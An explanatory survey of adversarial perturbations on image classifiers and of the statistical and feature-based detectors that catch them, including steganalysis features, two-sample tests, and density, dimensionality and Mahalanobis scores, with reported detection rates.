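# Statistical and minor-alteration detectors for adversarial examples with visible and imperceptible perturbations

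## What is a perturbation, how strong can it be, and what does a detector do?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, gets it wrong. In the best-studied case, a neural network misclassifies a photograph that looks unchanged to a person. The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original. One defence leaves the classifier unchanged and places a detector in front of it, which lets clean images through and rejects adversarial ones. Some detectors work best on strong perturbations and others on faint ones because of how attackers make the perturbations.

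### Classifiers and their mistakes

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, called a grey level, which programs usually rescale to between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten categories, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values each. ImageNet, the other collection that matters here, has larger photographs and 1,000 categories.

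In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) set out the notation that much of the field uses. For an input $x$, the network computes one raw score per class, the logit $Z(x)_i$. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest number, and that number is its confidence. A network can misclassify an altered input with high confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered images of handwritten digits and found that one network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

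An adversarial example is $x' = x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation added to an image $x$, $x'$ is still a valid image close to $x$, and the classifier mislabels $x'$. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label that the attacker picks in advance, which is harder.

Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values. If an attacker changes each value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the change at each pixel stays the same size. Random noise of that size has an expected effect of zero because its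 positive and negative contributions tend to cancel. The effect of a perturbation thus depends heavily on its direction, and a classifier can tolerate a good deal of random noise in an image yet misclassify it after a much smaller, deliberately chosen change.

Networks can have this weakness before any training. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that convolutional networks (the usual kind for images) with random weights very probably have adversarial examples at a distance of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ from an input $x$ with $d$ values, and that a single gradient step is enough to reach one. The proof applies to networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions and does not directly cover trained classifiers.

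### Measuring a perturbation

Attack papers mostly use three measures of size, all of them norms:

- $L_0$ counts how many pixels changed, whatever the amount.
- $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value.

Perturbation energy is the sum of the squared changes, $E = \sum_i \delta_i^2$, which is the square of the $L_2$ norm. Dividing $E$ by the number of values, $n$, and taking the square root gives the root-mean-square change, $\sqrt{E/n}$, a typical change per value that is comparable across images of different sizes. A limit on the $L_\infty$ norm also limits the energy. If no value may change by more than $\epsilon$, then $E$ is at most $n\epsilon^2$, and it reaches that maximum only when every value changes by the full amount.

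### Two families of attack

An attacker wants a confident error and a small perturbation, and these two aims conflict. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, sort attacks by how they settle the conflict. One family fixes a budget and looks for the worst error within it. The other insists only on an error and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces one. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, write the two problems for an untargeted attack roughly as follows, leaving out the condition that $x+\delta$ must remain a valid image:

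$$\text{fixed budget:}\quad \min_\delta P(\text{true class} \mid x+\delta)\ \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

$$\text{minimum distance:}\quad \min_\delta \|\delta\|\ \text{ with a wrong answer for } x+\delta$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, is the simplest fixed-budget attack. It computes how the classifier's loss (a measure of how wrong the answer is) would respond to a change in each pixel value, keeps only the sign, and moves every value by the full limit, $\epsilon$: $x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J)$. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes $\epsilon$ as both the limit and the amount of change. Carlini and Wagner stress that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find minimal perturbations.

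The basic iterative method (BIM), from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), replaces the single large step with many small ones and clips the result after each, so that no value changes by more than $\epsilon$ from the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does much the same from a random starting point inside the permitted region, often with several restarts. Both attacks keep altering the image after it has crossed into a wrong class, because further steps still raise the loss. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) calls these "maximum-confidence attacks".

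DeepFool, by contrast, stops just after the image crosses the classifier's decision boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes and score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the nearest point of the boundary lies at distance $|f(x)|/\|w\|_2$, called the image's margin. The smallest successful perturbation moves the image straight towards that point and just past it. Real networks have curved boundaries, so *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the network as linear around the current point, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the answer changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure that it crosses the boundary. Its perturbations had on average about a fifth of the norm of FGSM's, and on ImageNet less than a tenth. The paper gave FGSM the smallest limit that still fooled the classifier on 90% of images, but the same limit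 applied to every image, and FGSM changes pixels that hardly matter by as much as pixels that do.

The Carlini-Wagner attack puts both aims into one sum and minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\right)$$

where $t$ is the target class. The first term charges for energy. The second stops falling once the target's logit leads every other by $\kappa$, the confidence parameter, so beyond that point the attack gains nothing by pushing further. The constant $c$ sets the exchange rate between the terms, and a search finds a small value that still yields an error. Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa = 0$ for their main attacks, which leaves the image barely inside the wrong class. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out the cost: any further slight change may undo the error. A larger $\kappa$ buys a sturdier error with a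 larger perturbation.

Two later attacks change how the search works. Decoupled direction and norm (DDN; Rony and colleagues) keeps the perturbation on a sphere around the original image. The sphere shrinks by a small factor if the current image fools the classifier and grows if it does not. The search oscillates across the decision boundary, and the attack returns the smallest successful perturbation it finds. DDN attacked 1,000 ImageNet images in under 10 minutes, while Carlini-Wagner took more than 35 hours. The elastic-net attack (*EAD*; Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) adds a second penalty, $\beta\|\delta\|_1$, on the sum of the absolute changes. This favours perturbations that leave many values untouched. With $\beta = 0$, the formula reduces to Carlini-Wagner's.

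An attack's family indicates how strong its perturbation usually is, but some settings produce exceptions in both families. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled an ImageNet classifier using FGSM with a limit of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and a Carlini-Wagner attack with a large $\kappa$ can leave a strong perturbation.

### How far apart the two families are

In *Nowhere to Hide*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) measured the average perturbation that several attacks left on CIFAR-10 images. The first three rows below are for a limit of 0.1, and the Carlini-Wagner row is for $\kappa = 0$. The last two columns are calculated from the $L_2$ norms.

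| Attack | Average $L_2$ norm | Approximate energy | Root-mean-square change, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.405 | 29.2 | 24.9 |
| BIM | 3.184 | 10.1 | 14.6 |
| PGD | 3.804 | 14.5 | 17.5 |
| DeepFool | 0.232 | 0.054 | 1.07 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.75 |

Dividing PGD's norm of 3.804 by $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$ gives about 0.069 per value, or 17.5 grey levels out of 255. The same calculation gives 0.75 grey levels for Carlini-Wagner. PGD's norm is about 23 times Carlini-Wagner's, so its energy, the square of the norm, is about 540 times as large.

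The average change can be less than one grey level, even though images hold only whole numbers, because some values don't change at all. Liu and colleagues also report that the Carlini-Wagner attack changed 53% of the values, which is consistent with that average if most of those values moved by a single level, the smallest change a digital image can register. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding to whole grey levels slightly degraded their adversarial examples, which they sometimes had to repair one value at a time. For FGSM with a limit of 0.1, they found that rounding rarely makes a difference.

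FGSM's norm of 5.405 is nearly the maximum of 5.54 that a limit of 0.1 allows, while PGD's energy is a little under half the maximum. Attack evaluations often use a limit of 8/255, about a third as large, at which no attack could have more than about 110 times the energy of the Carlini-Wagner perturbation. The figure of 540 therefore depends on the settings, although a gap of one or two orders of magnitude is typical. The gap also appears on the larger images of ImageNet, where Liu and colleagues' norms for the same two attacks work out to 17.7 and 0.62 grey levels.

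### Strong is not the same as visible

Energy is a sum over pixels, so it does not measure how visible a perturbation is. PGD's energy of 14.5 is about what one would get by turning five black pixels white and changing nothing else. Anyone would notice five white dots on a dark coat but might miss them in a snowstorm. Visibility depends on texture, since a busy surface hides changes that would show in a clear sky. It also depends on colour, because people see differences in brightness more sharply than differences in hue, and on location, because people notice a smudge on a face sooner than one in a corner.

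Image size matters as well. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked a network that reads CT scans of 256 by 256 pixels. FGSM with limits up to about 0.05 fooled it on as many as 75% of images, with changes they describe as imperceptible. A perturbation at that limit can have an energy of 164, more than eleven times PGD's on CIFAR-10, spread over 21 times as many values. At limits of about 0.2 and above, the distortion was severe. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm perfectly measures what people perceive, and Rony and colleagues say the same of $L_2$ in particular. This matters less for a detector, because a program can pick up regularities in pixel values that no viewer would see.

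### What a detector does, and how to score it

Most detectors compute a suspicion score for each input and flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) defines the two most important measures of a detector's performance. The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Only successful adversarial examples count towards the detection rate, so when an attacker uses a very low limit on perturbation size, the rate covers only images whose classification a faint perturbation was enough to change.

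Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold, because a detector that flags every input detects 100% of adversarial examples. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean input. This area is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

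A detector can have good detection and false alarm rates and still be unusable when adversarial images are rare. Against PGD on CIFAR-10, the detector of Liu and colleagues caught 100% of adversarial images and raised false alarms on about 10% of clean ones. They tested it on roughly equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, so about 90% of its alarms were correct. If one image in a thousand were adversarial, the same detector would raise about a hundred false alarms for each true one.

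The rates also depend on what the attacker knows. All the attacks above assume full access to the classifier, including its weights, but attackers differ in what they know about the detector. An unaware attacker, the kind Liu and colleagues assume, knows only the classifier and does not try to evade a detector. An informed attacker also knows how the detector works and can shape the perturbation to keep the suspicion score low. Aldahdooh and colleagues place a third attacker between the two, who knows what type of detector is in use but has to estimate the rest. A detector with a high detection rate against unaware attackers can have a very low one against informed attackers.

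A statistical detector compares statistics of the input, or of the features a network computes from it, with those of clean data, and flags the input if they differ too much. A minor-alteration detector changes the input slightly, runs the classifier on both versions, and flags the input if the output changes too much.

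## How do statistical detectors recognise a strong perturbation?

A statistical detector relies on a property that clean images share and attacks disturb. The most useful pixel-level property is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Researchers looking for messages hidden in images had measured this property in detail years before adversarial examples became a concern, and their measurements also work well for detecting attacks. Other statistical detectors examine the values that the classifier computes before its final output.

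### Why neighbouring pixels are alike

Two adjacent points on a wall or a cheek reflect almost the same light, so their pixels usually have almost the same value. Pevný, Bas and Fridrich (2010), in *Steganalysis by Subtractive Pixel Adjacency Matrix*, counted the value pairs of horizontal neighbours in about 10,700 greyscale photographs. On a chart with one pixel's value on each axis, the pairs form a narrow ridge along the diagonal, where the two values are equal. The ridge keeps almost the same profile along its length, except at very bright pixels. A program can therefore study the difference between neighbours and ignore their brightness, which reduces 65,536 possible pairs of values to 511 possible differences.

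Even the noise in a photograph is correlated between neighbouring pixels. A camera's sensor adds random errors that are largely independent from one pixel to the next, but the camera then interpolates colours, removes noise and filters the picture, and these operations mix the values of neighbours. Steganography can hide a message in the finished photograph by raising or lowering scattered pixels by one grey level, which adds noise that never went through this processing. Detecting such messages is called steganalysis, and Pevný and colleagues designed their features to pick up the added noise.

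An FGSM perturbation is not random, but from one pixel to the next it looks much like noise, because nothing in the attack's formula makes the signs of neighbouring changes agree. Suppose that an attack moves every pixel by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, that both signs are equally common, and that the signs of neighbours have correlation $\rho$. The difference between two neighbours then changes by an amount whose mean square is

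$$2\epsilon^2(1-\rho).$$

With unrelated signs and $\epsilon = 8$ grey levels, this comes to 128. Its square root gives a typical change of about 11 levels, where the original difference may have been one or two. A smooth perturbation, with $\rho$ close to 1, barely alters the differences even if its energy is just as high. Detectors of this kind therefore respond to perturbations that are both strong and rough, which fixed-budget attacks normally produce.

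Here is a row of eight pixels from a smooth area, before and after a change of 8 grey levels up or down. Each difference is a pixel's value minus the value of the next pixel to the right.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 100 | 101 | 101 | 102 | 104 | 104 | 103 | 104 |
| Change | +8 | −8 | −8 | +8 | +8 | +8 | −8 | +8 |
| Altered value | 108 | 93 | 93 | 110 | 112 | 112 | 95 | 112 |
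| Original difference | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | |
| Altered difference | 15 | 0 | −17 | −2 | 0 | 17 | −17 | |

The difference between two neighbouring pixels is unchanged if both moved in the same direction and changes by 16 if they moved in opposite directions. The original differences all lie between −2 and 1, but after the perturbation four of the seven have a magnitude of at least 15. In a clean photograph, a difference that large normally marks an edge, and four edges in eight pixels are rare outside gravel or foliage.

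### SPAM, step by step

SPAM, short for subtractive pixel adjacency matrix, turns this observation into 686 numbers per image.

The method begins with the differences between neighbouring pixels. For the left-to-right direction, these are $D_{i,j} = X_{i,j} - X_{i,j+1}$, where $X_{i,j}$ is the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. Subtraction removes most of the picture's content and leaves mainly its noise, which is where a perturbation shows.

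SPAM then keeps only the seven difference values from −3 to 3. Larger differences occur mostly at edges and are rare, so a single image gives poor estimates of how often each occurs.

The next step measures how the differences follow one another. For each pair of successive differences, SPAM estimates how likely each value is to come third:

$$M_{x,y,z} = \Pr(D_{i,j+2} = x \mid D_{i,j+1} = y,\ D_{i,j} = z).$$

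These transition probabilities are called second-order because each depends on the two differences before it. Since $x$, $y$ and $z$ can each take seven values, there are $7^3 = 343$ of them.

In the row above, the pair (−2, 0) occurs both before and after the attack, but the next difference is 1 in the original row and 17 in the altered row, which is outside the range that SPAM keeps. The original row contains five triples of small differences, and the altered row contains none. If the signs of an attack's changes are unrelated from pixel to pixel, a small difference in a smooth area stays small only when both of its pixels change in the same direction, which happens half the time. After two small differences, the third therefore takes one of the seven small values with probability nearly 1 in a clean smooth area and about one half in an attacked one.

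SPAM repeats the calculation in eight directions: left, right, up, down and the four diagonals. A photograph's statistics hardly change if someone mirrors or flips it, so SPAM averages the four horizontal and vertical tables into one and the four diagonal tables into another. Each of the two resulting tables holds 343 probabilities, which gives the 686 features.

Experiments support the choice of second-order probabilities and a narrow range. Pevný and colleagues compared this version with two first-order versions, in which each probability depends on only one preceding difference. One used a range of −4 to 4 and had 162 features, and the other used −8 to 8 and had 578. The second-order version was the most accurate on every image collection they tried, and the wider first-order version did worse than the narrower one. Most of the information evidently lies in how small differences follow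 one another, and including rare large differences can reduce accuracy.

A separate classifier learns from examples which combinations of features indicate a perturbation. Pevný and colleagues used a support vector machine, and later work on adversarial examples used an ensemble of Fisher linear discriminants. A Fisher discriminant is a weighted sum of features, with weights chosen to separate the averages of the two groups as much as possible relative to the spread within each group. The ensemble trains many discriminants, each on a random selection of features, and combines their decisions, which keeps training manageable even with tens of thousands of features.

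### What SRM adds

Subtracting neighbouring pixels isolates noise only crudely, because it assumes that each pixel equals the one next to it. That assumption is wrong wherever brightness rises steadily, as in an evening sky. Predicting each pixel as the mean of the pixels on both sides avoids this error. For the values 100, 102, 104, it predicts the middle one exactly. The remaining error, called the residual, is more likely to be noise.

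The spatial rich model (SRM), from *Rich Models for Steganalysis of Digital Images* (Fridrich and Kodovský, 2012), uses 45 predictors at once. The linear ones predict a pixel from a weighted sum of its neighbours. The non-linear ones take the minimum or maximum of up to five linear residuals, for instance the smaller of the horizontal and vertical residuals. SRM rounds each residual to a coarse scale, cuts off large values, and counts how often each combination of four neighbouring residuals occurs. It repeats the counts at several levels of rounding. In *Feature Extractors for Steganalysis* (2011), Binghamton University's DDE Lab, which develops these features, gives the total as 34,671 features in 106 groups.

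SRM contains roughly fifty times as many features as SPAM. A perturbation that leaves simple pixel differences intact may still change the residuals of another predictor. However, SRM takes more computing time and needs more training images.

### The steganalysis detector of 2019

Goodfellow and colleagues had remarked in passing that adversarial examples are "a sort of accidental steganography". Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, took the remark literally and trained SPAM and SRM detectors on attacked images. The final version appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2019. (This is a different group from the one that measured perturbation norms in *Nowhere to Hide*.)

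They also added an estimate of which pixels an attack would probably change. For FGSM and BIM, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input for 100 randomly chosen target classes, rescale the absolute values to between 0 and 1, and average them into a map. For Carlini-Wagner, they run the attack towards 100 targets and average the sizes of the changes. The map is nearly the same for a clean image and its adversarial version, so the detector can compute it at the time of use. In ESRM, the enhanced version of SRM, each group of four residuals adds the highest map value among its pixels to its count, instead of 1. Enhanced SPAM similarly weights its transition probabilities by the map. Unlike plain SPAM and SRM, which need only the image, the enhanced versions also need the classifier.

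The experiment used VGG-16, a convolutional network, and 40,000 ImageNet photographs, with 25,000 for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph was paired with an adversarial version from an untargeted attack. The table gives the detection rate and then the false alarm rate, in per cent.

| Attack | Limit, in grey levels | SPAM | SRM | ESRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 94.3 / 5.1 | 97.9 / 2.4 | 98.1 / 1.9 |
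| FGSM | 4 | 95.6 / 4.3 | 98.2 / 1.9 | 98.7 / 1.6 |
| FGSM | 6 | 96.3 / 3.5 | 98.6 / 1.7 | 99.1 / 1.0 |
| FGSM | 8 | 97.1 / 2.9 | 99.0 / 1.1 | 99.4 / 0.7 |
| BIM | 2 | 94.1 / 6.0 | 97.0 / 3.3 | 97.2 / 2.9 |
| BIM | 4 | 94.7 / 5.2 | 97.2 / 2.9 | 97.7 / 2.5 |
| BIM | 6 | 95.5 / 4.4 | 97.6 / 2.5 | 98.2 / 1.9 |
| BIM | 8 | 96.0 / 3.9 | 98.1 / 2.0 | 98.8 / 1.2 |

Both rates improve slightly in every column as the limit rises. Raising it from 2 grey levels to 8 multiplies the energy of an FGSM perturbation by about sixteen, but SPAM's detection rate rises by less than three percentage points. Truncation probably explains part of this. If two equal neighbouring pixels change by 2 levels in opposite directions, their difference goes from 0 to 4, which is already outside SPAM's range, and a larger change only pushes it further out. Few people would notice a change of two grey levels in a photograph.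 Detection rates were lower for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, whose perturbations are much fainter.

The map helped SPAM more than SRM. Against FGSM with a limit of 2, it raised SPAM's detection rate from 94.3% to 97.0% and SRM's from 97.9% to 98.1%. SPAM's gain is a little odd, because FGSM changes almost every pixel by the same amount, so a map of likely changes should add little. Perhaps the map helps by adding information about the classifier's gradients to features otherwise computed only from pixels.

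For comparison, Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier detector that uses the activations of the network's late layers. It caught 82.6% of FGSM images at a perturbation limit of 2 and 95.4% at a limit of 8, so its detection rate depended much more on perturbation size.

The experiment favours the detectors, partly because each was tested on the same attack it was trained on. In practice a defender does not know the attack, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest running a series of detectors, one for each common attack. If a detection by any one of them is enough to flag an image, their false alarm rates may add up, so four detectors with rates of 2% each could flag as many as 8% of clean images. If one image in a thousand were adversarial, even ESRM's lowest false alarm rate in the table, 0.7%, would mean about seven false alarms for each true one.

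Detection also depends on the source of the images. Pevný and colleagues found that steganalysis is much harder on noisy pictures, such as scans of photographs, than on filtered or JPEG-compressed ones, because their neighbouring pixels are already less alike. The clean half of the 2019 test consisted of ordinary ImageNet photographs and included none with added random noise, which could resemble an attack in these features.

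The method also needs large images. Liu, Zhang and colleagues concede that it does not perform very well on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. An image of that size has only 928 horizontal triples of differences per colour from which to estimate 343 probabilities, while a 224 by 224 image, the size VGG-16 takes, has 49,504.

### One number instead of thousands

*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, from July 2026, reduces the comparison of neighbours to a single ratio. In that paper, Corbino (2026) defines the score of an image $x$ as

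$$T(x) = \frac{(Gu)^\top P\,(Gu)}{\sum_{i,j} x_{ij}^2}.$$

Here $u$ is the image written as one long list, with an extra border of repeated pixels. $G$ is a matrix that estimates the gradient, which is how fast brightness changes from place to place, and $P$ contains the corresponding weights. The numerator is the image's gradient energy, a weighted sum of squared gradients. The denominator is the sum of the image's squared pixel values. Doubling every pixel value leaves $T$ unchanged. "Mimetic" refers to a family of formulas for $G$ that stay accurate up to the edge of the image. The detector needs a threshold, which a defender would set from the scores of clean images, but it needs no training or access to the classifier.

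The row of eight pixels shows the principle, using plain differences instead of the mimetic gradient. The attack raises the sum of squared differences from 8 to 1,096, but it raises the sum of squared pixel values by less than 5%, from 83,863 to 87,719. In whole photographs, gradient energy rises by a much smaller factor because the edges already contain a good deal of it before any attack.

Corbino tested the detector on one photograph, a standard 227 by 227 pixel test image of peppers, with SqueezeNet as the classifier. The image was attacked with FGSM and 20-step PGD, both with a limit of 16/255. FGSM changed the predicted label from bell pepper to doormat and raised $T$ to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value, depending on the accuracy order of the gradient formula. PGD changed the label to maraca, with a confidence close to 1, but raised $T$ to only 1.9 to 2.2 times its clean value.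 PGD changes many pixels by less than the full limit, so it adds less gradient energy even though it fools the classifier more thoroughly.

He also added a smooth wave with the same maximum change per pixel. $T$ stayed within 1% of its clean value, as the formula with $\rho$ predicts when neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts.

This example demonstrates the mechanism, but a single picture can't provide a detection rate or a false alarm rate. Clean photographs vary widely in gradient energy (gravel has far more than sky), so PGD's factor of two is useful only if it exceeds most of that variation. SPAM and SRM avoid part of this problem because they learn what ordinary texture looks like from thousands of clean images. The perturbation limit here was also twice the largest in the 2019 experiment. The gradient energy of a perturbation grows roughly with the square of its limit, so at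 8/255 FGSM's factor should fall from 4.1 to about 1.8, and PGD's from 1.9 to about 1.2.

### Comparing whole sets of inputs

Classical statistics has its own tool for deciding whether two collections of data have the same origin, the two-sample test. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, applied one directly to raw inputs. It measures the maximum mean discrepancy between a set of $n$ inputs $a_i$ and a set of $m$ inputs $b_i$:

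$$\text{MMD} = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left( \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(a_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f(b_i) \right).$$

The test searches a family $\mathcal{F}$ of smooth functions for the one whose average differs most between the two sets. It then reshuffles and resamples the data 10,000 times to estimate how large a difference would arise by chance. The test assumes that new clean inputs come from the same distribution as the training data.

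On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the discrepancy grew with the strength of the attack. It was 0.105 between clean training and test images. FGSM raised it to 0.281 with a limit of 0.07 and to 0.603 with a limit of 0.275 (about 70 grey levels), while an attack that altered only about 20 pixels raised it to 0.14. The test also needed fewer images to detect the stronger attack. It rejected the assumption of a common origin in all 200 repetitions with 50 FGSM images at the larger limit, but needed 100 images for the attack on a few pixels.

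Grosse and colleagues stress that the test works only on sets of inputs. A defender can use it to detect an attack but not to identify which input to reject. Another weakness is that the test responds to every departure from the training data, whether or not it is an attack. In their own measurements, a blur raised the discrepancy to 1.021, and reducing the resolution raised it to 2.159, well above any of the attacks.

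To judge single inputs, they retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, this network put 99.8% of FGSM images with a perturbation limit of 0.2 into the extra class, and all of them at limits above 0.5. It also put 83.8% of the images from the attack on a few pixels into that class. Accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

### Statistics of the classifier's own features

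A classifier turns an image into a series of intermediate numbers, called features, before it computes the logits. An adversarial perturbation has to change these features to change the classifier's output. Several detectors therefore look for unusual feature values, and they differ mainly in how they define normal ones.

In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Li and Li (2017) get many samples from one image by treating each convolutional filter's output as a small picture whose pixels are draws from a distribution. Their detector records the minimum, the maximum and three percentiles for each filter, along with the average size of the values along the principal components, which are the directions in which clean images vary most, next most, and so on. Li and Li assume that these summaries stay within a typical range for clean photographs.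 A chain of classifiers, one per layer, then accepts clearly clean images early and sends doubtful ones to the next layer.

On ImageNet images perturbed with L-BFGS, an early attack that penalises the size of the perturbation, the detector's average accuracy was 90.7% with VGG-16 and 83.4% with AlexNet, an older and shallower network. The detector also correctly classified 97.3% of pictures that another group had evolved from scratch until AlexNet gave them confident labels, although people saw only patterns in them. It had never trained on such pictures. They have no original, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, but they show how much easier the task becomes when images differ greatly from natural ones.

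Li and Li also compared the features of adversarial and clean images along principal components. Adversarial images varied less than clean ones along the most important components. Along the last 1,000 to 1,500, where clean images hardly vary, some adversarial images lay five or ten standard deviations from the mean. A classifier trained on these last components separated the two groups with 99% accuracy, but Li and Li abandoned it because those components contribute almost nothing to the network's output and an informed attacker could easily remove the differences.

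**Kernel density.** Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, asked how crowded the neighbourhood of an input is. Let $f(x)$ be the features in the last hidden layer, $t$ the class that the network assigns, and $X_t$ the training images of that class. The density is

$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|f(x) - f(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

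where $\sigma$ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. The method assumes that clean images of a class lie close together in feature space. An adversarial image has the label of the wrong class but may lie on its outskirts, where the density is low.

Density estimation fails if the adversarial image sits among the clean ones. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* explains that the second half of the method is for inputs near the low-confidence region, where density is less effective. It runs the network many times while randomly switching off some units (dropout), and measures uncertainty by how much the output varies. Strong attacks can make this uncertainty lower for adversarial images than for clean ones. Only 4% of the images from a long BIM run had higher uncertainty than clean images, because the attack had moved them far past the decision boundary.

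**Local intrinsic dimensionality.** Two points can have equally crowded neighbourhoods of quite different shape, and Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, built a detector on that. In a space of $m$ dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as the $m$-th power of its radius. Counting how fast neighbours accumulate with distance thus gives an estimate of the dimension:

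$$\text{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

where $r_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest of $k$ neighbours. If three neighbours lie at distances 1, 2 and 4, the estimate is 1.4. If they lie at 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is 19, since in many dimensions almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface.

Ma and colleagues assume that clean images lie close to a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible images. A perturbation can use every dimension, so it probably leads off that surface. The detector computes the estimate at every layer of the network, typically from 20 neighbours among 100 clean images, and a logistic regression combines the results. Unlike in the steganalysis experiment, Ma and colleagues also included images with random noise of the same size as the perturbation and counted them as clean, so the detector could not succeed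 merely by detecting noise.

Their experiments compared two versions of BIM on CIFAR-10. One stopped as soon as the classifier made an error, and the other always took 50 steps. The area under the ROC curve was 0.825 for the first version and 0.998 for the second. With kernel density, the figures were 0.684 and 0.987. An attacker who only wants to cause an error doesn't need the steps beyond the boundary, and those steps make the features much easier to recognise.

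However, a larger pixel change does not always make an attack easier to detect. On the same images, dimensionality scored 0.989 against Carlini-Wagner and 0.824 against a single-step gradient attack, and kernel density also scored higher against Carlini-Wagner. Closeness to the boundary cannot fully explain this, since the BIM version that stopped early also ended close to the boundary.

In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that local intrinsic dimensionality is ineffective when the attacker makes the adversarial examples with a different network and transfers them.

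**Mahalanobis distance.** The detector of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, makes the most specific assumption. It supposes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, and that all classes share the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely the features spread in each direction. From the training images it computes $\Sigma$ and the mean $\mu_c$ of each class $c$. An input's score is

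$$M(x) = \max_c\ -\left(f(x) - \mu_c\right)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \left(f(x) - \mu_c\right),$$

the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, in units of the usual spread. A low score is suspicious. Suppose that the features vary with a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. A departure of 5 in the first direction gives a squared distance of 0.25, and the same departure in the second gives 25. This fits what Li and Li saw, namely that the most extreme deviations occur where clean images hardly vary. Ordinary distance, which kernel density and dimensionality use, treats the two directions alike.

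Lee and colleagues compute the score at several layers and combine the results by logistic regression. They also change each input slightly to raise its score. In their tests, this made images from other datasets easier to distinguish from images like those the classifier was trained on. The table shows the area under the ROC curve on CIFAR-10 for a 34-layer residual network, with detectors trained and tested on the same attack. The kernel density detector in the table also uses the classifier's confidence.

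| Detector | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.812 | 0.823 | 0.811 | 0.559 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.997 | 0.963 | 0.885 | 0.822 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.916 | 0.958 |

Here the strong attacks are easier for all three detectors to detect, or very nearly so. But dimensionality scores 0.822 against Carlini-Wagner, while Ma and colleagues reported 0.989 on the same image collection. The two groups used different networks and set up their experiments separately. A gap this large is a reason not to rely much on any single figure for a feature-based detector.

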